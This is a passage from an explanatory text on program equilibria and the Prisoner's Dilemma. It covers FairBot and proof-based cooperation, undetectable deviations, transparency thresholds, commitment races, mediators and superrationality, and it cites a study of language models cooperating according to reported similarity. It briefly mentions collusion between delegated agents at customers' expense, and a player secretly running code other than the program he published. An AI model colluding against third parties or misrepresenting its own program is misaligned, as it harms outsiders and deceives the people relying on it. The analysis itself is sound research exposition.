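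Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using its own random numbers. Each of the other two programs detects this in its own runs with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, she still gets 14 whenever she defects, and averages about 10.66. Either way she does better than the 10 she gets from full cooperation, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With a shared list, the other two would detect her defection together and could hire their lawyers at the same time.

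Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that learn about each other only by running each other cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. They leave open exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain.

The difficulty disappears in games where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, programs with separate lists can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each gets more than her minimax payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs is one such game, because cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

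Sometimes it is better if only one program runs the other. In another of their examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, who then receives $6. The second player can keep everything or return $4. Programs that both use the method of shortened lists can't sustain the fair exchange without shared randomness. The players can sustain it if the second submits a program that simply returns $4, and the first submits one that runs that program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times.

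A single run would not be enough. If the second player's program kept everything with probability q, it would pass a single run with probability 1 − q, and the second player would average (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. That average is $2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with $2 for always being fair. With two runs, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2.

### Do different programs cooperate with one another?

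Planners who don't coordinate might each choose a different method. Oesterheld's note examines five programs: the identity-checker, FairBot, a modified PrudentBot, his simulation program, and the program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other's. The identity-checker and the other four defect against each other, except in the rare cases when the simulation program cooperates outright. The other four all cooperate with one another, and any pair of them is a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3.

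Suppose Ann submits FairBot and Bob submits the simulation program. If there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, Ann's program cooperates. If Ann's program cooperates, so does Bob's, either outright or by copying hers. The proof system can therefore prove that if there is a proof that Bob's program cooperates, then it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that Bob's program cooperates, so Ann's program cooperates, and therefore Bob's does too.

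The simulation program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails PrudentBot's second test. Oesterheld relaxes the test by requiring only a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This works if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a PrudentBot with a θ of 0.9 cooperates with the simulation program. One with a θ of 0.99 defects and gets 0.15 on average, while the simulation program's planner loses 0.05. Whoever writes a PrudentBot therefore has to guess how large an ε other people will use.

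The table shows what a planner gets on average from each program under the standard payoffs if the proof searches have high enough limits and ε is 0.01.

| | Exact copy | Copy with an added comment | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-checker | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulation program | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.01 |

### When someone can overrule the program

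Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms. They finish their proofs and print their moves at the same time, so neither computer's output can affect the other. By the reasoning of CDT, a FairBot could then gain 1 by printing "defect" at the last moment. Critch replies that this is impossible, because a program that would defect at the last moment is not a FairBot, and the other program would find no proof that it cooperates.

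The planner's choice doesn't raise this difficulty, because the other program reads her code after she submits it. Her choice of program therefore affects the other program's move, which gives a CDT planner a causal reason to submit FairBot. Oesterheld sees it as an advantage of program games that one can ask which code a person should submit without first settling how the program itself should reason.

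This holds only if the program itself makes the move. If Bob can change "cooperate" to "defect" before the move counts, he gains 1, and Ann's program cannot detect this from his published code. He could also publish FairBot and secretly run a different program. Tennenholtz assumes that the players carry out the moves their programs select, and Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their setup.

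Ann can still gain even if she isn't certain that Bob's published program will make his move. Suppose it does so with probability e, and otherwise Bob defects. If both publish FairBot, Ann's program cooperates and she gets 2e − (1 − e) = 3e − 1 on average. If she publishes DefectBot, Bob's side defects either way and she gets 0. She should publish FairBot if she thinks e is above 1/3. But Bob gains by overruling his program whenever he can, so her estimate of e should depend mainly on whether he can, and much less on his promises.

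## How much must the programs see of each other, and which outcome results?

FairBot and the other programs described so far can read their opponent's whole code. People in a Prisoner's Dilemma have to judge each other by manner and reputation, and most companies don't publish their software's code. A planner therefore needs to know whether cooperation is still possible when each player knows only part of how the other decides.

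### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Gauthier approached this question through character. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer makes whichever move pays him best, so he always defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximizers too, and defects against everyone else. If everybody can see everybody's disposition, choosing a disposition is a game of its own, which Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, sets out as a table. With the standard payoffs it looks like this:

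| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Straightforward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Constrained maximizers never do worse here than straightforward maximizers, and sometimes do better. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) describes how Gauthier reaches this conclusion by comparing two arguments. He rejects the argument that straightforward maximizers do better whatever other people do, since defecting always gains 1. That argument treats other people's moves as fixed, but they depend on the disposition those people see. This resembles the dispute over two-boxing, but a CDT planner can agree with Gauthier because she chooses the disposition before the others react to it.

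Nobody thinks that people are fully transparent. Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", so that others can guess their dispositions better than chance. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for her own kind and gets exploited. In all other meetings both sides defect and get 0. The average payoffs are:

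Constrained: 2rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward: 3rq

The constrained maximizer does better when 2rp is greater than 3rq + (1 − r)q, which simplifies to:

p/q > 1 + 1/(2r)

Suppose that half the population is constrained, and that constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 percent of the time and mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own 30 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates, p/q, is about 2.7, above the 2 needed for constrained maximizers to do better. They average 0.65, and straightforward maximizers average 0.45. If only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 6. With the same recognition rates, constrained maximizers then average −0.11 and straightforward maximizers 0.09. Even when almost everyone is constrained, the ratio must be above 1.5. The disposition therefore does best where it is already common, which leaves open how it would become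 common.

Gauthier's formula ignores the case where one constrained maximizer recognizes another who doesn't recognize her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation, but with the standard payoffs the average stays the same. If each recognizes the other with probability p, independently, each gains 3p from the other's cooperation and loses p through her own, for a net gain of 2p, as before. Franssen's more serious objection is that Gauthier's reasoning may hold only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, the newcomer can no longer take r as given.

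Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that leading game theorists came to dispute whether the dilemma is the right tool for moral theory. One of them, Ken Binmore, accuses Gauthier of the fallacy of the transparent disposition. In his view, people can't commit themselves to a disposition just by choosing it, or make others see which one they have. The most profitable character would be a straightforward maximizer who looks constrained.

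The economist Robert Frank argued that evolution gave people signs of character they can't fake, and he could point to evidence that liars tend to give themselves away through facial expressions they don't control. Wärneryd doubts that such signs would last. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would do better than any of them, and green-bearded defectors would spread. In the formula, q would rise towards p, and the ratio would fall towards 1, where constrained maximization is never advantageous.

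Wärneryd also asks about the dispositions Gauthier leaves out. Someone might cooperate with everybody, or only with straightforward maximizers. Gauthier doesn't specify how his two types would act toward such people, so the types are not yet complete strategies.

### What the other side has to be able to detect

A planner who submits a program can choose it at will, which answers half of Binmore's objection. The other half is whether the other side can see what she chose, which is a matter of degree. Duclaux and colleagues model the degrees by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. It depends on which program the opponent actually is, but two different opponents can produce the same belief.

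Their main theorem concerns what they call undetectable deviations. Ann has these if, whatever program she submits and whatever belief it receives about Bob's, she could replace it with another that looks the same to Bob's program and makes whichever move she likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria without randomization have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's Nash equilibria without randomization. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

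Suppose Ann and Bob have submitted programs that cooperate with each other. Ann replaces hers with a look-alike that defects. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and Ann gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. This argument rules out mutual cooperation even if only one of the two players can deviate undetected. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in any program game.

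So the amount of information matters less than whether it helps predict the other program's move. Bob's program might be given the name of the person who wrote Ann's program, its language and its length, but these give Bob no reason to have his program cooperate if a defecting program could share them all. But a single yes-or-no fact can be enough, as with the delegates who learn only whether the other's instruction belongs to the cooperative class. Tests are an intermediate case. If Bob can try out Ann's program on sample inputs, she can still change what it does on every other input, so the tests deter her only if her program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

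### A contest among eight programs

The theorem covers the case where the programs learn nothing useful about each other. To see what happens as they learn more, Duclaux and colleagues fixed a small library of programs and computed every equilibrium, starting with full transparency.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Treats the other program as that program treats CooperateBot |
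| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program does to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them |
| FairBot | Cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will |
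| Reversed FairBot | Defects if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will |

The last two are called DupocBot and CupodBot. A planner may also pick her program at random, with probabilities she chooses. There are 21 "extreme" equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built by mixing, and they fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each | Programs in use |
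|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 | FairBot, alone or with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) |
| Mutual defection | 4 | 0 | 0 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot |

FairBot is the only program that both planners use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. It keeps the other planner from gaining by exploiting programs that cooperate more readily. Suppose Bob submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot with probability 1/3. If Ann submits DefectBot, she gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against FairBot, an average of 2, which is no more than she would get by cooperating. If Bob submitted FairBot any less often in this example, Ann would do better with DefectBot. FairBot can have a lower probability when Bob also sometimes submits TitForTatBot,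 because TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot.

All three groups are equilibria, so the list doesn't settle which outcome to expect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated an evolving population in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows whenever it earns more than the average. They ran the simulation from 1,000 randomly drawn starting mixtures, and every population ended in full cooperation. In 955 of the runs, FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together. FairBot survived every run, with a final share between 15 and 100 percent.

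The result depends a little on which programs take part. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, which each cooperate with everyone except one named program, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. The troll aimed at FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it while FairBot scores 0. In libraries of seven and twelve programs, every population again ended up cooperating.

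How FairBot fares against DBot and EBot depends on an open mathematical question, which is roughly whether a proof that a search of a given length will fail can itself fit within that length. The figures above assume that it can't. If it can, there are five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 95.9 percent of populations reach full cooperation, while the rest are still defecting when the simulation stops.

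These simulations favour cooperation in one respect, because every starting population contains some of each program, including FairBot. Planners who had never heard of FairBot wouldn't start from such a mixture. The simulations also model slow adjustment by trial and error, which doesn't help two planners who must each submit one program and play once.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues then made each program uncertain about which opponent it faced, giving it a belief that puts most weight on programs resembling the actual opponent. They measured resemblance in two ways, by how often two programs make different moves against the same opponents and by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely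 programs takes 3 bits of information, so at a t of 0.5 the belief provides 1.5 bits.

Each program also has a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
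|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium results in mutual defection when t is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of t where they cycle among several programs and both sides cooperate about a fifth of the time.

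Programs that require certainty thus need full transparency, while less cautious ones can cooperate with less than half a bit of information. But the experimenters set the caution level, and every program in a run shares it. A planner who could choose her own level would have to weigh the cooperation she gains from being less cautious against the risk of exploitation, because a FairBot that acts on probabilities can be wrong about its opponent. The thresholds also depend on the open question about proofs. Under the opposite assumption, cooperative equilibria can appear at low transparency, vanish and then return, and Duclaux and colleagues do not claim a single threshold in that case.

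### Seeing a single number

A program can cooperate even when it sees less than a list of probabilities. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each program sees only a single number, which measures how different the two programs are.

In the simplest example, each planner submits a threshold. Her program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than her threshold, and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise. Each program draws its noise separately, and any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

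Suppose both planners submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both programs always cooperate. Now Ann lowers her threshold by a small amount x. Bob's program sees a gap of x plus noise, so it defects with probability x. Ann's program sees the same gap and has a lower threshold as well, so it defects with probability 2x. With the standard payoffs, each of her own defections gains her 1 and each of Bob's costs her 3:

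Ann's payoff = 2 + 2x − 3x = 2 − x

Ann loses by lowering her threshold. Raising it doesn't help either, because that also opens a gap and makes Bob's program defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though each program's only information about the other is a noisy measure of distance. The measure works because Ann can't make her program less cooperative without changing the number Bob's program receives.

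As with FairBot, a planner who follows CDT has reason enough to submit such a program.

Getting programs to learn this behaviour is harder. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. When the two networks took turns adapting to each other from a random start, they ended at or near mutual defection in all 26 runs. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does so too. The researchers then added a stage before the two began adapting to each other, in which each network was trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. With this stage, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.8.

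Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the idea on nine language models. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and asked it to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine defected nearly every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all above that. The cooperation rates are rough estimates because each score had ten trials, but the models clearly differed.

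These models submitted no rule that could affect the score, and many of them reasoned as EDT would, treating the score as the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player who considers switching moves assumes that the other will switch too with probability b and will otherwise stay put. If b is 0, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, a player who considers leaving mutual defection expects 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 from cooperating, so she switches if b is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees b as a mere correlation will defect whatever the value of b.

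The score's reliability depends on how it is calculated. When researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated at a score of 100 percent. Scores based on exam answers or personality tests have a related flaw, as the theorem about undetectable deviations shows. A planner could submit a model that gives the same answers on the test but defects in the game. The score would stay high, and the other side would be wrong to cooperate.

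### More equilibria than anyone wants

Transparency makes mutual cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Results of this kind, such as Katz's for contracts, are called folk theorems. Tennenholtz's 2004 folk theorem for program games shows that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each gets at least her minimax payoff, the lowest the other could hold her to. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Kalai and colleagues, extends this to outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices, even if either player remains free to make no commitment. Coarser information doesn't shrink the set of sustainable outcomes by much. Wärneryd shows that programs which see only the class of the other's strategy can get arbitrarily close to any such outcome, given suitably chosen classes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues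 prove a similar result for programs that see only a single number.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, so mutual defection qualifies, and so do some very unequal bargains. Suppose Bob's program always cooperates and Ann's cooperates half the time. Ann then averages 2.5 and Bob averages 0.5. Each program can enforce this bargain by defecting against any program that departs from it. Bob would prefer the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation, but if he submits a different program he gets at most 0.

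Two planners who write their programs separately face the selection problem, because they have to arrive at the same equilibrium. This problem can arise even if both want full cooperation. In the 1970s Nigel Howard studied games in which one player's rule can respond to the other's rule. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in these games if one player imitates the other, who cooperates only with imitators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the players are supposed to settle who takes which role.

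A well-chosen measure of similarity can rule out some outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff. The game has to treat the players alike, and each player's move has to add a fixed amount to each payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure has to be symmetric, rate copies as most alike, and reveal little about programs that are very different. Under these conditions, if Ann were getting less than Bob in an equilibrium, she could do better by submitting a copy of his program. This rules out the unequal bargain above, but not equal bargains with low payoffs. In the threshold example, two planners who both submit 0.5 are also in equilibrium, and their programs cooperate only half the time, for an average payoff of 1 each.

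### Races to commit

When unequal bargains are available, each planner has a reason to commit first. For example, each might be able to submit one of two programs. A demanding program accepts only the bargain that gives its planner 2.5, and defects against any program that refuses it. A yielding program accepts that bargain when it faces a demanding program, and otherwise cooperates fully.

| | Bob's program yields | Bob's program demands |
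|---|---|---|
| Ann's program yields | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Ann's program demands | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Ann can publish a demanding program that she can't withdraw, and Bob reads it before he writes his own, he gets 0.5 by yielding and 0 by demanding, so he yields and she gets 2.5. Bob would like to do the same to her. Each wants to commit early, even before learning much about the other. If both hurry and neither sees the other's program in time, they may both demand and get nothing. In the equilibrium where they randomize, each demands half the time, so both demand a quarter of the time, and they average only 1.25 each. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in a 2019 post as the commitment races problem.

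Bob could try to protect himself with a program that refuses every unequal demand, as an FDT agent refuses blackmail. If Ann expects this before she commits, she has no reason to make such a demand. But if her program is already fixed, he loses 0.5 by refusing and gains nothing. He therefore has to commit to refusing early, which means he too is racing to commit first.

Other proposals try to reduce the harm from the clash without first settling who should win. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem", so it uses safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced for players who act through delegates. The planners replace the original game with one in which both do at least as well, however the delegates would have played the original. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains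 how one can know this without predicting the outcome, for example by assuming that the delegates would play two games with the same structure in the same way.

One version in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses a "token game", in which the players only announce moves. They promise beforehand which outcome of the real game will follow each pair of announcements, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise. Ann and Bob could agree that if both announce demands, both will cooperate a quarter of the time instead of always defecting, which gives each of them 0.5.

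*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers planners who may be wrong about which program the other will submit, and has their programs renegotiate when they would otherwise clash. Under mild assumptions about the planners' beliefs, each planner prefers a program that allows renegotiation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely safe Pareto improvements apply.

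However, making clashes milder can lead to more demands. If Ann and Bob keep demanding half the time, the agreement raises their average from 1.25 to 1.375. But once a clash pays 0.5, demanding is never worse than yielding. If both respond by always demanding, each gets 0.5, less than the 1.25 they averaged without the agreement. The improvement is safe only if the delegates choose their demands as though a clash still paid nothing.

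## What changes if one planner, or two identical planners, choose for both players?

Conflicts over unequal bargains arise because separate planners write the programs. If one planner chose both Ann's and Bob's moves, she would have no other planner to race against. She would pick one of the four cells in the Prisoner's Dilemma table.

### One planner for both players

The argument for defecting compares a player's two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. A planner who sets both moves has no reason to hold either fixed, so the argument doesn't apply to her. She compares the combined payoffs, which are 4 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 0 if both defect. If she is acting for the players' sake, she would not choose mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is better for each of them.

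Her choice among the other cells depends on whose interests she serves. Suppose she gives Ann's payoff a weight of w and Bob's a weight of 1 − w. Mutual cooperation then scores 2, while having Ann defect against a cooperating Bob scores 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1. She prefers to have Ann defect if w is above 3/4, that is, if she cares more than three times as much about Ann as about Bob.

The planner might also serve someone other than the players. If the prosecutor in Tucker's story were the planner, both prisoners would confess. A planner who does serve the players can harm other people. In the earlier example of two competing firms, a common owner would cut output to raise the combined profit, and customers would pay more. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, warn about this kind of collusion at other people's expense.

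*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds that a central planner may choose badly if she doesn't know what the players want, and that central planning concentrates power in one agent. Ann and Bob therefore need a reason to hand over their moves. A promise to cooperate for anyone who delegates wouldn't give them one, because if Bob delegated, Ann would do best to keep her own move and defect, which would earn her 3.

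### A mediator who acts only for those who delegate

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution in which players may delegate to a mediator, a reliable third party who plays only for those who give her the right to. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, call the resulting game, in which each player can either delegate or play in person, a mediated game.

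Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma. She cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs, the mediated game is:

| | Bob delegates | Bob cooperates in person | Bob defects in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann delegates | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
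| Ann cooperates in person | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects in person | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Delegating always earns Ann more than cooperating in person. It earns her 2 more than defecting in person if Bob delegates, and the same as defecting if he doesn't. Delegating therefore weakly dominates both alternatives, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. The same is true for Bob. If both delegate, either would earn less by choosing in person instead.

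These are also the payoffs from hiring a flexible lawyer in the divorce example. But two flexible lawyers have to recognize each other, while a single mediator only has to know who has delegated to her. She doesn't need to see the other player's move, code or character. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that such a "minimal" mediator can sustain any outcome that a better-informed one could. The players have to know her plan in advance and trust her to follow it, and they can't take back a move once they have delegated it.

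Extra information could even weaken the case for delegating. Suppose the mediator saw and copied the move of a player who hadn't delegated. If Bob cooperated in person, Ann would get 2 by delegating and 3 by defecting, so delegating would no longer always be at least as good as defecting.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing, though she also loses nothing if delegating is free. If the mediator charges each delegator a fee of 0.5, delegating is better for Ann than defecting only if she thinks the chance that Bob will delegate is above 1/4. The mediator could avoid this problem by charging only when both players delegate, and the players would then accept any fee below 2.

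A mediator who only recommends moves would achieve nothing here, because a player told to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting, whatever she recommended to the other player.

McAleer and colleagues worry about mediators who use the people who delegate to punish those who don't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this doesn't hurt the delegator, because defecting is her best move anyway. In other games it can leave delegators much worse off. McAleer and colleagues give the example of a restaurant booking platform that sends all its users to one restaurant to spoil the evening of one person who booked for himself. Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each player to submit a move and say whether they want to delegate. She changes the delegators' moves only if this leaves none of them worse off than the moves they submitted. If Ann and Bob both delegate and submit "defect", she changes their moves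 so that each gets 2 instead of 0.

### How far a mediator can favour one side

Players who can refuse to delegate can limit a mediator's bias but not eliminate it. Suppose that when both players delegate, she always cooperates for Bob but defects for Ann with probability x. Ann averages 2 + x and Bob averages 2 − 3x. Bob gets 0 if he defects in person against the mediator, so he gains by delegating if x is below 2/3. At x = 0.6, Ann averages 2.6 and Bob 0.2. A planner who could compel Bob might leave him with −1.

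The players can therefore also disagree about which mediator to use. Tewolde and colleagues have each player propose a mediator and then vote for every proposal they approve of, with a random draw to settle ties. They prove that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the whole procedure, including the proposals and the vote, although mutual defection remains one too.

A mediator who can restrict people's choices may leave someone worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two parties choose AI agents to bargain for them. Each can pick an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. Two expensive models without the tool would give them 3.91 and 4.23, so choosing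 the agents is itself a dilemma. If a platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses 0.05 and would not have agreed to the ban without compensation from the first.

### Two identical planners in separate rooms

Now suppose Ann and Bob each have their own planner. The planners are identical but sit in separate rooms, and each writes down one move that the other side can't see. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar dilemma between psychological twins, who can't communicate but know they reason the same way.

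The planners are most alike if they are two copies of a deterministic program and receive the same input. They are then certain to write the same move, so with the standard payoffs Ann and Bob get either 2 each or 0 each. An EDT planner writes "cooperate" because writing it is conclusive evidence that her twin does too. An FDT planner cooperates because she regards both moves as the output of one procedure.

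A CDT planner replies that nothing she writes has any effect in the other room. Whatever is on the other sheet, "defect" earns her client 1 more than "cooperate". She can agree that the two sheets will match and that both clients would be better off if both planners wrote "cooperate", but she denies that this gives her a reason to cooperate, because she controls only one sheet.

If both copies have written "defect", the two sides disagree about what Ann would have received had her planner written "cooperate". On the causal view, Bob's planner would still have defected and Ann would have received −1. On the other view, a program that cooperated on this input would have done so in both rooms, so Ann would have received 2. Neither outcome was possible, since the program defects on this input. But the CDT planner bases her choice on outcomes in which the copies act differently from each other,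 which she knows can't happen. This makes exact copies a harder case for CDT than people who only resemble each other.

The case with two identical planners depends on the planners being exact copies and receiving the same input. If one received "You are planning for Ann" and the other received "You are planning for Bob", their outputs could differ.

### What delegating to identical planners changes

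Delegation alone doesn't solve the problem. The planners face the same payoff table as the players did, with "write 'cooperate'" in place of "cooperate", so CDT planners will both write "defect". Giving each planner her own planner would only repeat the problem, as happened with contracts that fine a delegate for defecting.

Delegation can, however, make the two sides more alike. Ann and Bob may be strangers who fall short of EDT's threshold of 2/3 for cooperating, while two copies of one adviser exceed it. If both hand their moves to copies of an EDT adviser, they each get 2. But if Ann expects Bob to do this whatever she does, she can keep her own move, defect and get 3. She has a reason to use the adviser only if doing so affects Bob's side or is evidence about it.

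Whether there is one planner or two can depend on timing. For example, Soares and Fallenstein's CDT program plans for both players if it rewrites itself before someone copies it, but once it has been copied, each copy plans only for itself.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument from copies to people in his 1983 columns for *Scientific American*. He called a player *superrational* if she assumes that a symmetric problem has one right answer and that every equally rational player will find it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she therefore considers only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, and she cooperates.

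Hofstadter tested this by writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single move, which would be played against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 in total and each cooperator $15. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. Intelligent people who receive the same letter evidently don't all reach the same answer, so a planner who relies on being similar to another planner needs evidence of that similarity.

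Even superrational players can't do everything a single planner could. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each send a telegram, and the sender wins a prize if exactly one of them does. If everyone follows the same rule, the best rule is to send a telegram with probability 1/20, and somebody then wins about 38 percent of the time. A single planner could guarantee a win by naming one person to send the telegram. This limitation doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the pair does best when both players make the same move.

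Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, accepts the conclusion that cooperation is rational but finds this kind of argument too quick. Two players who both defect are also doing the same thing, so the assumption that they will act alike doesn't show which act is rational. He also notes that the argument is hard to apply to players in different situations.

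### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's alternative is a new kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is independent of the other's. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the choices may be correlated, and each player evaluates a move by what the other is likely to do *given* that move. Every move that a player might make must have the highest expected payoff by this standard. For example, the following probabilities form a dependency equilibrium under the standard payoffs:

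| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ann defects | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 2/3, and she expects 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/3, and she expects 3 × 1/3 = 1. Neither move is better for her, and the same holds for Bob. If their choices were independent and each cooperated half the time, she would expect 1.5 from defecting and 0.5 from cooperating.

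Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium, but this case needs a more careful definition. If Ann never defects, the probability of Bob's move given that she defects is undefined. Spohn considers a series of cases in which every pair of moves has a positive probability, and lets the probability of every pair except mutual cooperation shrink towards zero. If Bob nearly always defects when Ann does in these cases, defecting is worth close to 0 to her and cooperating close to 2. No dependency equilibrium of this game gives either player more than 2. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one.

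The definition doesn't explain why the choices would depend on each other. If Ann's move influenced Bob's and his influenced hers, there would be a causal loop. Spohn avoids the loop by placing the dependence between the decisions that lead to the moves. Decisions take time, so influence could pass back and forth between them before either player acts. He used a similar idea to defend one-boxing, but that defense only required the agent to be committed to her own earlier decision.

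Prisoners in separate cells can't exchange influence in this way. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, a sceptic raises this objection, and the theory's defender asks why people shouldn't be entangled if photons can be. His more serious answer is that both players believe in their common rationality, and rationality requires them to see their decisions as linked. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Cooperation is rational if the decisions are linked, but the only link between the prisoners is that each expects the other to find cooperation rational.

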